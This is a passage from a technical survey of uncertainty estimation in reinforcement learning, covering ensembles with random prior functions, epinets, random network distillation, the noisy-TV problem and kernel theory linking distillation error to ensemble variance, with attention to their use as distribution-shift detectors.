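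*Distributional* value learning estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The spread of that distribution reflects randomness in the returns, so more data need not narrow it. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and another always gives 0.9. An agent knows both distributions, draws a return from each, and picks the action with the higher draw. It chooses the first action half the time, so its average reward per step is 0.2 lower than if it always chose the second, no matter how long it runs.

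In a second experiment, the agent has to move a cart to swing up a pole and balance it. It is rewarded only while the pole is upright near the centre, and is penalised for moving. DQN, D4PG (a distributional algorithm) and a bootstrapped ensemble without priors never achieved a positive return, whereas the ensemble with priors learned the task. D4PG differs from DQN in other ways too, so its failure is weak evidence about distributional learning. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, varying the scale of the prior changed the agent's behaviour qualitatively, but each setting was run with only three seeds. These experiments all measure exploration, and none tests whether the ensemble's variance separates shifted inputs from familiar ones.

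### Choosing β

In the three-member example, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 changes the estimates in state B from 3, −3 and 0 to 30, −30 and 0. The estimates in state A stay at 0 because the corrections grow along with the priors. Both ensembles fit the visited states perfectly, so neither training error nor error on held-out data from the same distribution can distinguish them. Finding out which spread matches the errors in states like B would require true values from those states. One could estimate $\beta$ from how much the values vary among familiar states, but this assumes that they vary equally elsewhere, which may not hold under distribution shift. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which uses an ensemble of 100 small networks with priors, describes the scale of the priors as expressing a prior belief about uncertainty.

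For exploration, the prior scale $\beta$ can be chosen by trial and error. Osband and colleagues tried several values on the grid and chose $\beta=10$. On the pole task, a small $\beta$ left the agent standing still to avoid the penalty for moving, and the effect of a large one took longer to train away. Either mistake shows up in the agent's returns, whereas a deployed detector gives no comparable feedback until it misses something.

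A wrong prior scale can also change which inputs look most unfamiliar. Suppose resampling gives the members' estimates a standard deviation of 0.5 in a familiar but noisy state. In state B, which is unvisited, the priors produce a standard deviation of 2.45 at $\beta=1$ and 0.245 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the familiar state therefore has a higher standard deviation than state B and looks less familiar.

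### How shared layers reduce diversity

Ensemble members often share most of their layers to save computation, and their heads receive only the features $\phi(x)$ that the shared layers compute. If a new input $x'$ has $\phi(x')=\phi(x)$ for some familiar $x$, each head gives the same output for $x'$ as for $x$. In the lava world, the bridge never moved during training, so its position carried no information and the shared layers could learn to ignore it. If they do, the features stay the same when the bridge moves, and the heads agree on the old route into the lava. Prior functions that take the shared features as input can't help, because their values stay the same too. To help, a prior function would need access to the original observation.

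Heads can also become alike when the features do change. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) considers classification heads on a frozen feature extractor. All the heads get the same features, labels and training objective, so they can learn similar decision rules even though their weights differ. Adding more heads then helps little. The paper proposes an extra training objective that encourages the heads to agree on clean, familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere.

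*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar objective to Q-functions, encouraging agreement in the training environments and diversity in a second set of environments. This gives engineers more control than a random prior, but it enforces disagreement only on the kinds of shift they thought to include. In the zero-reward case, members can reach a common prediction where they have no data. This is a counterexample to the paper's argument that members will not have converged to a common prediction in an environment significantly different from training.

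Sharing layers saves computation, and Lin and colleagues found that it also improved the heads' individual scores in the four Atari games where it lowered vote entropy.

### Cheaper and more varied ensembles

A full ensemble with 20 members needs about 20 times the computation of one network. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate members with a random input. An *epistemic neural network* computes $f_\theta(x,z)$, where the *epistemic index* $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution. The variation in the output across draws of $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which $z$ is a random whole number from 1 to $K$ that selects a member (*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2023).

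The cheaper design is the *epinet*, a small network attached to a large base network:

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+e^{L}(\tilde x,z)+e^{P}(\tilde x,z)$$

The base network gives $\mu(x)$. The epinet takes an input $\tilde x$ and has a learnable part $e^L$ and a frozen random part $e^P$, which serves as the prior function. *E-PINNs* (2025) applies this design to physics problems and gives the two parts the same architecture but different initial weights. Measuring uncertainty takes one pass through the large base network and many passes through the small epinet. However, an epinet that receives only the base network's features has the same problem as an ensemble with shared layers.

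Osband and colleagues report that networks with an epinet outperform ensembles of a hundred or more members with a small fraction of the computation. They measure the quality of *joint predictions*, which cover several inputs at once. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" and "dog" 50% each for each of two photos of the same unfamiliar animal. Only the joint prediction shows whether the 50% reflects ignorance of the species or chance. If it reflects ignorance, the classifier should give 50% to two wolves and 50% to two dogs. If the classifier treats the two labels as independent chance events, it gives 25% to each of the four combinations.

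*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) took an epinet trained on the ImageNet photo collection and tested it on shifted images. Its joint predictions were much better than those of a single network or an ensemble, and it needed little more computation than the single network. But good joint predictions about labels do not show that a threshold on the epinet's spread would detect shifted images. In reinforcement learning, *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an epinet to estimate uncertainty in Q-values learned from a fixed dataset. If the index is Gaussian and the epinet is linear in it, the Q-values are also Gaussian, which makes their uncertainty faster to compute.

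*Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) instead uses an ensemble with two types of model, which represent the distribution of returns differently. A *categorical* model learns the probabilities of a fixed grid of possible returns. A *quantile* model learns the returns that correspond to a fixed set of equal probabilities. The two types generalise differently to inputs without data, so they can disagree there without a prior function.

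With 4 models, this method explored better than bootstrapped DQN with prior functions and 20 models. On grids like the diver's, up to size 100, it roughly halved the median number of episodes without a reward. Versions with only one type of model did clearly worse. In a 3D maze with three levels of difficulty, this method was the only one tested that found the goal in all ten runs at every level.

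The members of Zanger and colleagues' ensemble all train towards the same target, the average of their own distributions. They can all fit this target closely, and so agree, even when it is wrong. To compensate, Zanger and colleagues add a separate learned bonus that sums the disagreement expected over future steps. When they removed this bonus and trained the models independently, exploration got worse.

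This ensemble would also have the opposite problem as a detector, because its members can disagree where data is plentiful. Suppose the return from a familiar state is always 4. A quantile model can represent this exactly, but a categorical model whose grid contains only 0 and 10 must assign 60% to 0 and 40% to 10 to match the average. The method measures disagreement by the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. A finer grid reduces this distance, but more data does not.

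### Tests on inputs missing from the training data

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, tested prior functions directly as detectors. They took eight standard regression datasets, sorted each by one input variable and removed the middle third from training. The detector had to separate familiar points from removed points where the model's error exceeded the 90th percentile of its errors on familiar points. The table gives averages over the eight datasets for ensembles of ten.

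| Ensemble | AUROC | Correlation of spread with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Standard network as prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Fourier prior, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Fourier prior, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

Standard prior functions barely improved on the bootstrap, beating it on four datasets and losing on four. The likely reason is the same problem as in state C, on a larger scale. Small random networks were almost straight lines over the range of a one-dimensional example. If a prior is a straight line, $f_k$ can cancel it at both ends of a gap in the data with another straight line. That line also cancels the prior throughout the gap, so the members agree there despite having no data.

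The Fourier prior avoids this by adding up many cosine waves with random frequencies. Its *length scale* sets how far apart two inputs must be before their prior values become nearly unrelated. With a short length scale, cancelling the prior at the edges of a gap reveals little about its values inside. This version beat the bootstrap on seven of the eight datasets. The figure of 0.844 is somewhat inflated because it uses a length scale of 0.25, which was the best of five on this same test. An engineer who doesn't know what shift to expect can't choose the length scale that way.

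In the last column, the bootstrap's spread tracked the size of the errors better than that of the prior-based ensembles, although the bootstrap was worse at finding unfamiliar points. The prior-based ensembles learned to cancel their priors without using the labels, a setup close to RND, while a separate network made the predictions. Their spread could therefore reflect where the data lay but not how hard the labels were to predict. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating how wrong the system will be may need different methods.

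Q-learning adds another difficulty, because the prior appears on both sides of the update. In effect, $f_k$ trains on the altered reward

$$r+\gamma\beta p_k(s',a')-\beta p_k(s,a)$$

For a move from A to B in the three-member example, with a true reward of 0 and $\gamma=0.9$, member 1 trains on 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and member 2 on 0.9 × (−4) + 1 = −2.6. Diaz-Bone and colleagues argue that these differences act as noise that destabilises learning. They propose separate networks to learn the rewards, cancel the prior and pass the remaining uncertainty back from later states.

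They tested this on the pole task by freezing a partly trained policy and learning only its values. With ordinary updates, the ensemble's spread was almost the same in frequently visited states as in rare ones, so a detector could hardly have used it to tell them apart. With separate networks, the spread fell in frequently visited states and stayed high elsewhere. On a simulated running robot, separating the networks improved detection consistently only at length scales of 2.5 and above, and 2.5 is ten times the value that worked best on the regression datasets.

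## How does random network distillation measure novelty?

Random network distillation trains one network to copy the output of another, random network, and uses the copying error as its novelty score. Rewards and values don't enter the score. In contrast, the members of an ensemble that estimates values can disagree either because a state is unfamiliar or because its rewards are hard to learn.

### The algorithm

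The *fixed random target* is a network $f$ whose random weights never change. It turns an observation $x$ into a list of numbers. The *predictor* $\hat f$ sees the same observation, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\lVert\hat f(x;\theta)-f(x)\rVert^2$$

This squared difference is the *distillation error*. Suppose the target's output for a new screen is (0.8, −0.3) and the predictor's is (0.2, 0.5). The error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. After training on similar screens, the predictor outputs (0.7, −0.2) and the error is 0.02.

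Burda and colleagues combine the bonus with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of picking the action with the highest Q-value. Training works as follows:

1. An agent takes random actions for a short time to collect the mean and standard deviation of every pixel.
2. The policy plays 128 copies of the game for 128 steps each. The distillation error on each new screen is the bonus for the action that led to it.
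3. The algorithm divides the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sums, which keeps them on a similar scale across games and over time.
4. PPO updates the policy using the game's rewards and the bonuses.
5. The predictor trains on a random quarter of the same screens, which lowers the bonus for similar screens later.

The policy receives the last four frames, but the target and predictor networks receive only one, so the score can miss a change in how objects move.

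PPO also needs an estimate of future reward. RND gets this by adding the outputs of two heads, one that predicts future game rewards and one that predicts future bonuses. With separate heads, the game's rewards can stop counting at "game over" while the bonuses continue into the next game. If game rewards also continued, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. If bonuses stopped, the risk of losing them would deter the agent from a dangerous jump towards an unseen room. The heads can also have different discount factors, and the best results came from 0.999 for game rewards and 0.99 for bonuses. When both kinds of reward stopped at game over, two heads were no better than one, contrary to what Burda and colleagues expected. A shift detector needs only the target and the predictor, so it can omit both heads.

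### Why the inputs need normalising

Before an observation reaches the two networks, RND subtracts each pixel's running mean, divides by its running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. Burda and colleagues call this step crucial because the target's weights are frozen, so they cannot grow during training to compensate for small inputs.

For example, suppose a robot's joint sensor reads between 0.50 and 0.51, and one of the target's outputs changes by 0.2 for each unit of input. Over the sensor's whole range, the output changes by only 0.002, so a predictor that always outputs the same number would be almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar readings. If the sensor's standard deviation is 0.0025, normalising stretches the range to four units. The output then changes by 0.8, and the predictor has to learn how it depends on the reading.

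Clipping limits detection because the networks cannot distinguish a moderately unusual pixel value from an extreme one. If a pixel has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, values of 160 and 250 normalise to 6 and 15, and both are clipped to 5. A detector also has to freeze the mean and standard deviation after training. If they keep updating, they gradually adjust to a lasting shift in brightness, and the shifted values no longer look unusual.

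### Four sources of error

A prediction error can be high for reasons other than novelty. Burda and colleagues list four:

1. *Scarce data.* The predictor has trained on few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it is what an exploration bonus should measure.
2. *Randomness.* The right answer varies by chance, so no predictor can get it right every time.
3. *A misspecified model.* The predictor lacks necessary information or is too limited to represent the answer.
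4. *Failed optimisation.* A good predictor exists, but training does not find it.

RND is meant to remove the second and third sources of error. The target is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. If the predictor has the same architecture as the target, it can in principle match that output exactly, since it could have the same weights. The fourth source remains. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, a blog post about the method by two of the paper's authors, omits it from a shorter list of sources.

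If training made the predictor a perfect copy of the target network, the error would be zero everywhere and the score would be useless. Burda and colleagues tested this concern on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions while keeping the total number of images constant. The zeros stood for states an agent has seen many times, and the other digit for rarely visited ones. On new images of the other digit, the error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. They conclude that ordinary gradient-based training does not generalise well enough to eliminate the error on unfamiliar inputs.

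That conclusion was too broad. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026), Jeong, Lee and colleagues trained RND on points around a circle. The error was low near the circle, as it should be, but also in the empty middle, far from any data. Scores in the two regions overlapped, so no threshold could cleanly separate them. This resembles the gap in the regression data that standard prior functions failed to detect. A predictor that matches a smooth target on all sides of a gap can match it inside the gap too. The MNIST test shows that more data lowers the score, but a detector also needs the score to stay high where there is no data.

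### The noisy TV

Agents get stuck at the noisy TV when their bonus is the error of a *forward model*, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. Suppose a television shows the result of a coin toss, and the feature to predict is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The forward model has to predict before the toss, so its best prediction is 0, and its squared error is always 1. RND's predictor receives the screen after the toss. It only has to learn the target's fixed output for each of the two screens, so its error can fall to zero.

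OpenAI claims that this makes RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". The argument works for a coin or a television with a few channels, because each image recurs. But an agent watching white noise on an 84 × 84 screen, which has 7,056 pixels, could go through its whole training without seeing the same frame twice. The error then falls only if the predictor learns a rule that matches the target on white noise in general. Such a rule exists, so the uncertainty is epistemic in principle, but learning it may take more data than the agent ever collects.

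*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a 3D maze, where an agent searches for a red box and can at any moment choose to watch a television that shows a fresh white-noise image. RND gave the noise larger bonuses than anything else, including the box. Over 4 million training steps, it also did worse at finding the box than PPO with no bonus. The paper's remedy is a second network that learns to reconstruct RND's errors, and the agent gets a bonus only for errors that this network reconstructs badly. This improved RND's results by about 25%, enough to pass plain PPO narrowly (0.90 compared with 0.85), although noise still earned the largest bonuses. These results refute the claim that RND is immune to noise, though the training was short compared with the billions of frames in the original Atari experiments, and a longer run might have reduced the agent's attraction to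 the noise.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tests a milder version of the noisy-television problem, in which the television expands a grid to 371 states. PPO with RND spent roughly two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent that learns by trying to reach a given goal. RND's success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent. Since the noise adds only a finite set of states, RND's attraction to it should eventually fade.

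Another remedy is to reward improvement in a prediction instead of its error, since a forward model never gets better at predicting static. Burda and colleagues thought this required too much computation at scale, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the idea.

Noise poses a different problem for a shift detector. A new pattern of static on a camera image is literally unfamiliar, so a high score is not exactly a mistake. But if every frame contains new noise that doesn't affect the task, the error from that noise can hide the smaller error from a change that does.

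### The Atari results

Burda and colleagues tested RND on six Atari games with rare rewards, training on about 2 billion frames per run in most experiments. They compared it to PPO without a bonus and to a forward-model bonus that was otherwise identical to RND. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Forward-model bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
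| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND became famous for its result on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the previous best average score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state was 3,700. An agent trained only on the bonus, without the game's reward, found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. Bootstrapped DQN's best score in the same game was 100, but it trained on a tenth as many frames with a different learning algorithm, so comparing it with RND's score doesn't isolate the effect of the exploration method.

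The forward-model agent's score of 400 reflects the noisy-TV problem, with sticky actions as the source of randomness. Sticky actions repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, and the experiments used them to prevent agents from memorising a sequence of moves. As a result, an agent standing at the edge of a room cannot know whether its next step will take it into the next room. The forward-model agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms, where its predictions kept failing. RND avoided this behaviour because both rooms soon became familiar.

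RND rarely completed the first level. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key opens one door. The agent must save two keys for the last two doors instead of spending them on nearer doors that bring an immediate reward. According to Burda and colleagues, the bonus was too small to make saving the keys worthwhile, and the agent found the solution only by chance. Le and colleagues note that later agents, including Never Give Up and Agent57, combined the random-target idea with a memory of the current episode.

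OpenAI says small implementation details also made the difference between an agent that never leaves the first room and one that can finish the level.

### Does the bonus follow novelty?

Success at exploration does not prove that the score measures novelty well. *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?* (Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, undated preprint) trained an agent on the RND bonus alone in a small square world where it observes only its coordinates. A good novelty score for a state should never rise as training continues. At episode 10, the bonus in the top left corner was 0. By episode 20, it was about 0.2, the highest in that world. For a detector, at least one of these scores is wrong. If the agent had not visited the corner by episode 10, the 0 is a miss, and if it had, the 0.2 is a false alarm. Predictors with more capacity had the same problem, so limited capacity does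 not explain it.

The agent was also poor at collecting the bonus. At episode 20, it collected an average bonus of 0.62 per episode, while an agent moving at random collected 21.5. The bonus changes as the predictor learns, and the policy had not adapted to these changes.

Mahankali and colleagues then replaced RND with intrinsic rewards from a random network that they partly re-randomised at intervals, so the rewards did not depend on novelty. On 13 Atari games in which RND clearly beats plain PPO, the random rewards matched or beat RND in most, including *Venture*, although RND did better on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Changing the agent's rewards from time to time may therefore account for much of RND's benefit. If so, RND's Atari scores are weak evidence for its accuracy as a detector, since a bonus can help an agent explore even when it ranks states in the wrong order.

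A plot in the original paper suggests that the bonus could produce false alarms. Burda and colleagues plot the bonus over the episode in which an agent first picks up a torch. The largest spike occurs at the torch, which is new to the agent. Smaller spikes occur when the agent loses a life or narrowly escapes an enemy, which are relatively rare events that it has already experienced several times.

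### A score without a unit

The distillation error is harder to interpret than a visit count because, as Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, it is an unnormalised distance between two networks' outputs. If the target's and predictor's outputs were both ten times larger, every error would be a hundred times larger for the same observations. Burda and colleagues rescale the error by dividing it by a standard deviation, while *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) also subtracts a running mean, so a familiar state can have a negative bonus. An engineer can therefore interpret an error of 0.3 only by comparing it with errors on held-out familiar data. Rescaling does not affect the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but an engineer has to set a new alarm threshold for each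 new pair of networks.

The rate at which the score falls depends on the optimiser. In a simplified example, suppose each visit to a state leads to one update, which shrinks the difference between the networks' outputs by 10%. After 20 visits, the squared error is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of its initial value. If each update shrinks the difference by 5% instead, about 13% of the squared error remains, so the second score is almost nine times the first. A bonus based on exact counts would be $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22, in both cases.

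Burda and colleagues had to work around this dependence. They first ran RND with 32 parallel games. With 128, the predictor would have trained on four times as much data per update, and the bonus might have faded before the policy could learn from it, so they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the screens. With 1,024 games, they trained it on about 3%. In a detector, the networks stop changing after training, but the same dependence affects rare situations that the training data did cover. For example, the learning rate may affect whether a driving system trained on twenty snowy mornings treats the next one as familiar.

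Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, identify three further weaknesses of RND. The bonus shrinks towards zero as the predictor learns to generalise, it differs too little between states, and it depends on a good initialisation of the target. They collected 2,700 states from a game of *Montezuma's Revenge*, trained RND on the earlier ones and tested it on later ones. The score was useful only near the start and then faded. RND's target separated different rooms well but gave similar outputs for different situations within a room, so the predictor could easily copy them. RND could therefore have difficulty detecting a shift like the one in the lava world, where the bridge moves by a single cell.

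If all the scores fade by the same factor, their order stays the same and a detector works just as well with a lower threshold. Detection gets worse when generalisation shrinks the scores of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones, as in the middle of Jeong and colleagues' circle. The comparison in Pecháč and colleagues may be somewhat unfair to RND, because their version subtracted the mean from each input but did not divide by the standard deviation, a step in the normalisation that Burda and colleagues consider crucial for a frozen target.

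*Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* also found this dependence on initialisation. It is harder to work around, because an engineer would need OOD examples to find out that a detector's random starting weights make it work poorly.

### Changing the target

Random Distribution Distillation (RDD), the method that Fang and colleagues propose, gives the score a unit by adding noise on purpose. Each time the agent visits a state $s$, the algorithm draws the target output from a normal distribution with a fixed mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The best prediction after $n$ visits is the average of the $n$ draws, and for each output

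$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{average of the draws}-\mu(s))^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, the expected score is 0.25 after four visits and 0.01 after a hundred. The randomness that causes problems for a forward model is harmless here because the score compares the prediction with the known mean, not the latest draw. If $\sigma$ is zero, the method reduces to RND. Distributional RND, a variant with several random targets, approaches this method as the number of targets grows.

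The formula describes an ideal predictor that learns each state's average exactly. For a real network, Fang and colleagues prove only that the score is at most $\sigma^2/n$ plus a term for how far the predictor is from the ideal one, and this term still depends on the optimiser. This upper limit keeps the score low in states that the agent has visited often and the predictor has learned well, which helps to avoid false alarms. It does not ensure a high score in states without data, so an unvisited state will also get a low score if the predictor happens to generalise to it.

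Self-supervised network distillation (SND) addresses the lack of variety in the target's outputs by training the target too. Pecháč and colleagues test three training objectives. The simplest pushes the outputs for different screens apart while keeping them close for two altered copies of the same screen. The predictor's task becomes harder, and in the test on later states from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the novelty score stayed well above zero for unseen states. With one point counted per reward, the best SND version averaged 8.9 in that game, compared with 5.3 for RND. In *Jumper*, a platform game with a single reward at the end, it averaged 9.8 and RND almost nothing. In *Venture*, the two did about equally well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another successor, BYOL-Explore, which also learns its target but predicts it for the next state.

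A more sensitive target can also respond more to noise. Neither RND nor any version of SND scored in *Pitfall!*, which Pecháč and colleagues attribute to the game's blinking and randomly moving creatures, which the agents treated as novel. A changing target also brings back a source of error that RND was designed to avoid, because the correct output for a familiar screen changes during training. Using SND as a detector would require freezing the target and then training the predictor to match it before setting a threshold.

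Jeong and colleagues keep the target fixed but replace the random network with random cosine waves, much like the Fourier prior that Diaz-Bone and colleagues used in ensembles. A *bandwidth* setting has the same role as the length scale in that prior, and a small bandwidth makes it hard for the predictor to extrapolate the target into gaps in the data. Jeong and colleagues report better separation of novel from familiar inputs on robot-control and Atari benchmarks. But too small a bandwidth would make even new examples of familiar situations hard to predict, and the right value depends on how large a change must be to matter for the task.

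## What kind of uncertainty is the distillation error?

RND's score measures how badly one network copies a random function unrelated to the agent's task, so it isn't obvious what kind of uncertainty a high score indicates. Under idealised conditions, the score estimates how much an ensemble of networks would disagree. That disagreement is epistemic uncertainty, but it depends only on the training inputs and the networks' design.

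### Copying as fitting zeros

Burda and colleagues suggested the link to ensembles when they introduced RND. In an ensemble with prior functions, each member adds a fixed random network to a trainable one. If the training labels are all zero, each trainable network has to learn the negative of its fixed network, which is RND's copying task with the sign reversed. If the fixed network outputs 0.8 for some input and the trainable one outputs −0.7, the member predicts 0.1 and the squared error is 0.01.

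If the predictions of an ensemble's members average zero, the mean of their squares is their variance. Each output of RND therefore acts as one ensemble member, and the distillation error estimates the variance of an ensemble that is learning to predict zero everywhere.

The estimate of uncertainty about the zero function is useful only if that uncertainty resembles uncertainty about the function the system has to learn. In linear regression with known noise it does, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the labels. In the earlier example of a single unknown number, the variance after $n$ measurements was $1/(n+1)$ whatever the measurements were. For neural networks, Burda and colleagues offered the link as an interpretation but didn't prove it.

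### Why the error is rarely too low

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) proves two claims about networks that learn to copy random functions. The first is that their errors are never smaller than the Bayesian posterior uncertainty about the random target, given the distribution it was drawn from and its outputs on the training inputs.

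Suppose that, given the target's outputs on the training inputs, its value at a new input is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The best guess is 0, which has a squared error of 1, equal to the posterior variance. A guess of 0.5 has a squared error of either 0.25 or 2.25, which averages 1.25. No training method can produce a predictor that does better on average than the Bayesian learner's best guess, so any predictor's expected squared error is at least the posterior variance.

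The guarantee holds only on average over random targets. A single predictor can still match its target at a new input by chance, so Ciosek and colleagues add a safety margin when they use only a few targets. The guarantee also depends on the hypothetical learner's prior. RND's low error in the empty middle of Jeong and colleagues' circle need not contradict the guarantee, because a prior that favors smooth functions would also give low uncertainty there.

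A score that is high everywhere is conservative, because it never underestimates uncertainty, but a detector built on it would flag every input. The second claim, that the errors shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows, addresses this problem. It assumes more about the predictor than the first claim does, because the predictor must be able to represent the target closely and must learn to do so in training. In tests on standard image tasks, Ciosek and colleagues found that this approach detected OOD images better than ensembles did.

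### The neural tangent kernel

These claims give a lower bound on the error and describe its limit with plentiful data, but they don't give its size at a particular new input. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that size for networks with infinitely many units in each layer. Its main tool is the *neural tangent kernel*.

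When training changes a network's output for one photo, it does so by changing weights that also affect the outputs for other photos. The kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how strongly a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. It is the inner product of two gradients,

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where each gradient lists how much the output would change with each weight. The kernel is large when the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same weights in the same way.

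In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training because the network learns new features. In an infinitely wide network, each weight barely moves, so the kernel keeps its initial value, which depends only on the architecture, not on the random draw of the weights. This makes it possible to calculate the result of training exactly.

Suppose RND trains on a single input $X$. Before training, the difference between predictor and target is a random number $e_0(X)$ at the training input and $e_0(x)$ at some other input $x$. Training removes the difference at $X$ entirely and carries part of this correction over to $x$:

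$$e(x)=e_0(x)-\frac{k(x,X)}{k(X,X)}\,e_0(X)$$

Now assume that $k$ also describes how strongly the initial differences at two inputs are correlated. Averaging the squared error over random initial weights then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e(x)^2\right]=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,X)^2}{k(X,X)}.$$

The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the part that the training input removes.

A Gaussian kernel has the form $k(x,x')=e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between $x$ and $x'$ and $\ell$ is the length scale. With this kernel, the expected squared error is 0 at the training input, 0.63 at a distance of one length scale and 0.98 at two. The error rises smoothly as inputs become less familiar, as a shift detector requires.

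With a linear kernel, $k(x,x')=xx'$, an input far from all the data can instead look fully known. If the training input is $X=1$, the expected squared error at $x=10$ is 100 − 10²/1 = 0. This kernel describes networks that can only represent straight lines through the origin, so if predictor and target agree at 1, they have the same slope and agree everywhere. Adding a constant term to the networks changes the kernel to $1+xx'$ and raises the error at 10 to 101 − 11²/2 = 40.5. But a second training input anywhere else makes the error zero everywhere, because two points determine a line.

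Some deep networks have a blind spot similar to that of linear models. Many deep networks use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling every input value doubles the output. If the predictor and target are both such networks and match on an image, they also match after every pixel value is doubled, so the error stays at zero. A detector built on them could not flag the brighter image, even if the system that uses the camera fails on it.

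### Half the error equals the ensemble's variance

The main theorem in Zanger and colleagues concerns RND with $K$ outputs and an ensemble of $K+1$ networks with the same architecture and independent random starts. If all the networks are infinitely wide and train to convergence, then at any input

$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e_i(x)^2\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}\bigl(f_j(x)-\bar f(x)\bigr)^2$$

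have the same probability distribution. The expression on the left is half of RND's mean squared error, and the one on the right is the ensemble's sample variance.

The factor of one half appears because RND's error contains randomness from two networks, the fixed random target and the predictor's starting weights, and their variances add, while an ensemble member has only one random start. The ensemble needs an extra member because its average prediction has to be estimated from the members, whereas the expected difference between RND's two networks is known to be zero.

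A corollary in the preprint also equates the averages of the two quantities. Its printed equation omits the factor of one half, but its proof sketch and the main theorem include it. The factor doesn't affect a detector's AUROC, but it matters to an engineer who uses the score as a variance, for example by adding it to a noise estimate.

An RND model and an ensemble can disagree about an input even though their scores have the same distribution. Both scores vary with the random initial weights, and they vary less as $K$ grows. RND's score for an input falls below a tenth of its expected value about one time in four with one output, and about once in 6,000 with ten. Such chance matches between the predictor and target may explain why *Reliability Quantification of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control* found that RND's score sometimes drops on unknown states.

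If the outputs are independent, as these figures require, adding more of them should be a remedy that needs little extra computation. They are independent at infinite width, even though they share all the hidden layers. In ordinary networks, shared layers can make the outputs alike, as with the heads of bootstrapped DQN.

The conservatism argument also applies to the ensemble. In this theory, a member's random error at a new input is its initial output there minus a guess based on its initial outputs at the training inputs. The ensemble's variance is the expected squared error of that guess, so it is at least the posterior variance of a Bayesian learner whose prior is the distribution of initial outputs. Halving RND's error therefore doesn't make it overconfident compared with that learner.

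### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

The one-point formula used a single kernel for both how training spreads from one input to another and how the initial errors are correlated. A standard network has a different kernel for each. Therefore, the variance of an ordinary ensemble, and so the error of standard RND, generally does not equal the posterior variance of the corresponding Bayesian model.

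Zanger and colleagues make the two kernels equal by changing RND's target. The neural tangent kernel is a sum of contributions from each layer. The last layer's contribution equals the kernel of the predictor's initial outputs, so the new target supplies the contributions of the earlier layers. They compute the target for an input by taking the gradient of the untrained predictor's output with respect to every weight before the last layer, multiplying each entry by its own fixed random number and adding up the results. The covariance of the initial errors then equals the neural tangent kernel.

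With several training inputs, the variance of the error after training becomes

$$k(x,x)-k(x,\mathcal X)\,k(\mathcal X,\mathcal X)^{-1}k(\mathcal X,x),$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the whole training set. This is the one-point formula with the division replaced by a matrix inverse, and it needs no factor of one half. It is the posterior variance of a Bayesian learner whose prior over functions has the neural tangent kernel as its covariance.

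Each output of this "Bayesian RND" also gives a random draw from the posterior when its signed error is added to a separate network's estimate of the average prediction. A model with $K$ outputs provides up to $K$ independent draws, which an agent could use for Thompson sampling instead of an ensemble.

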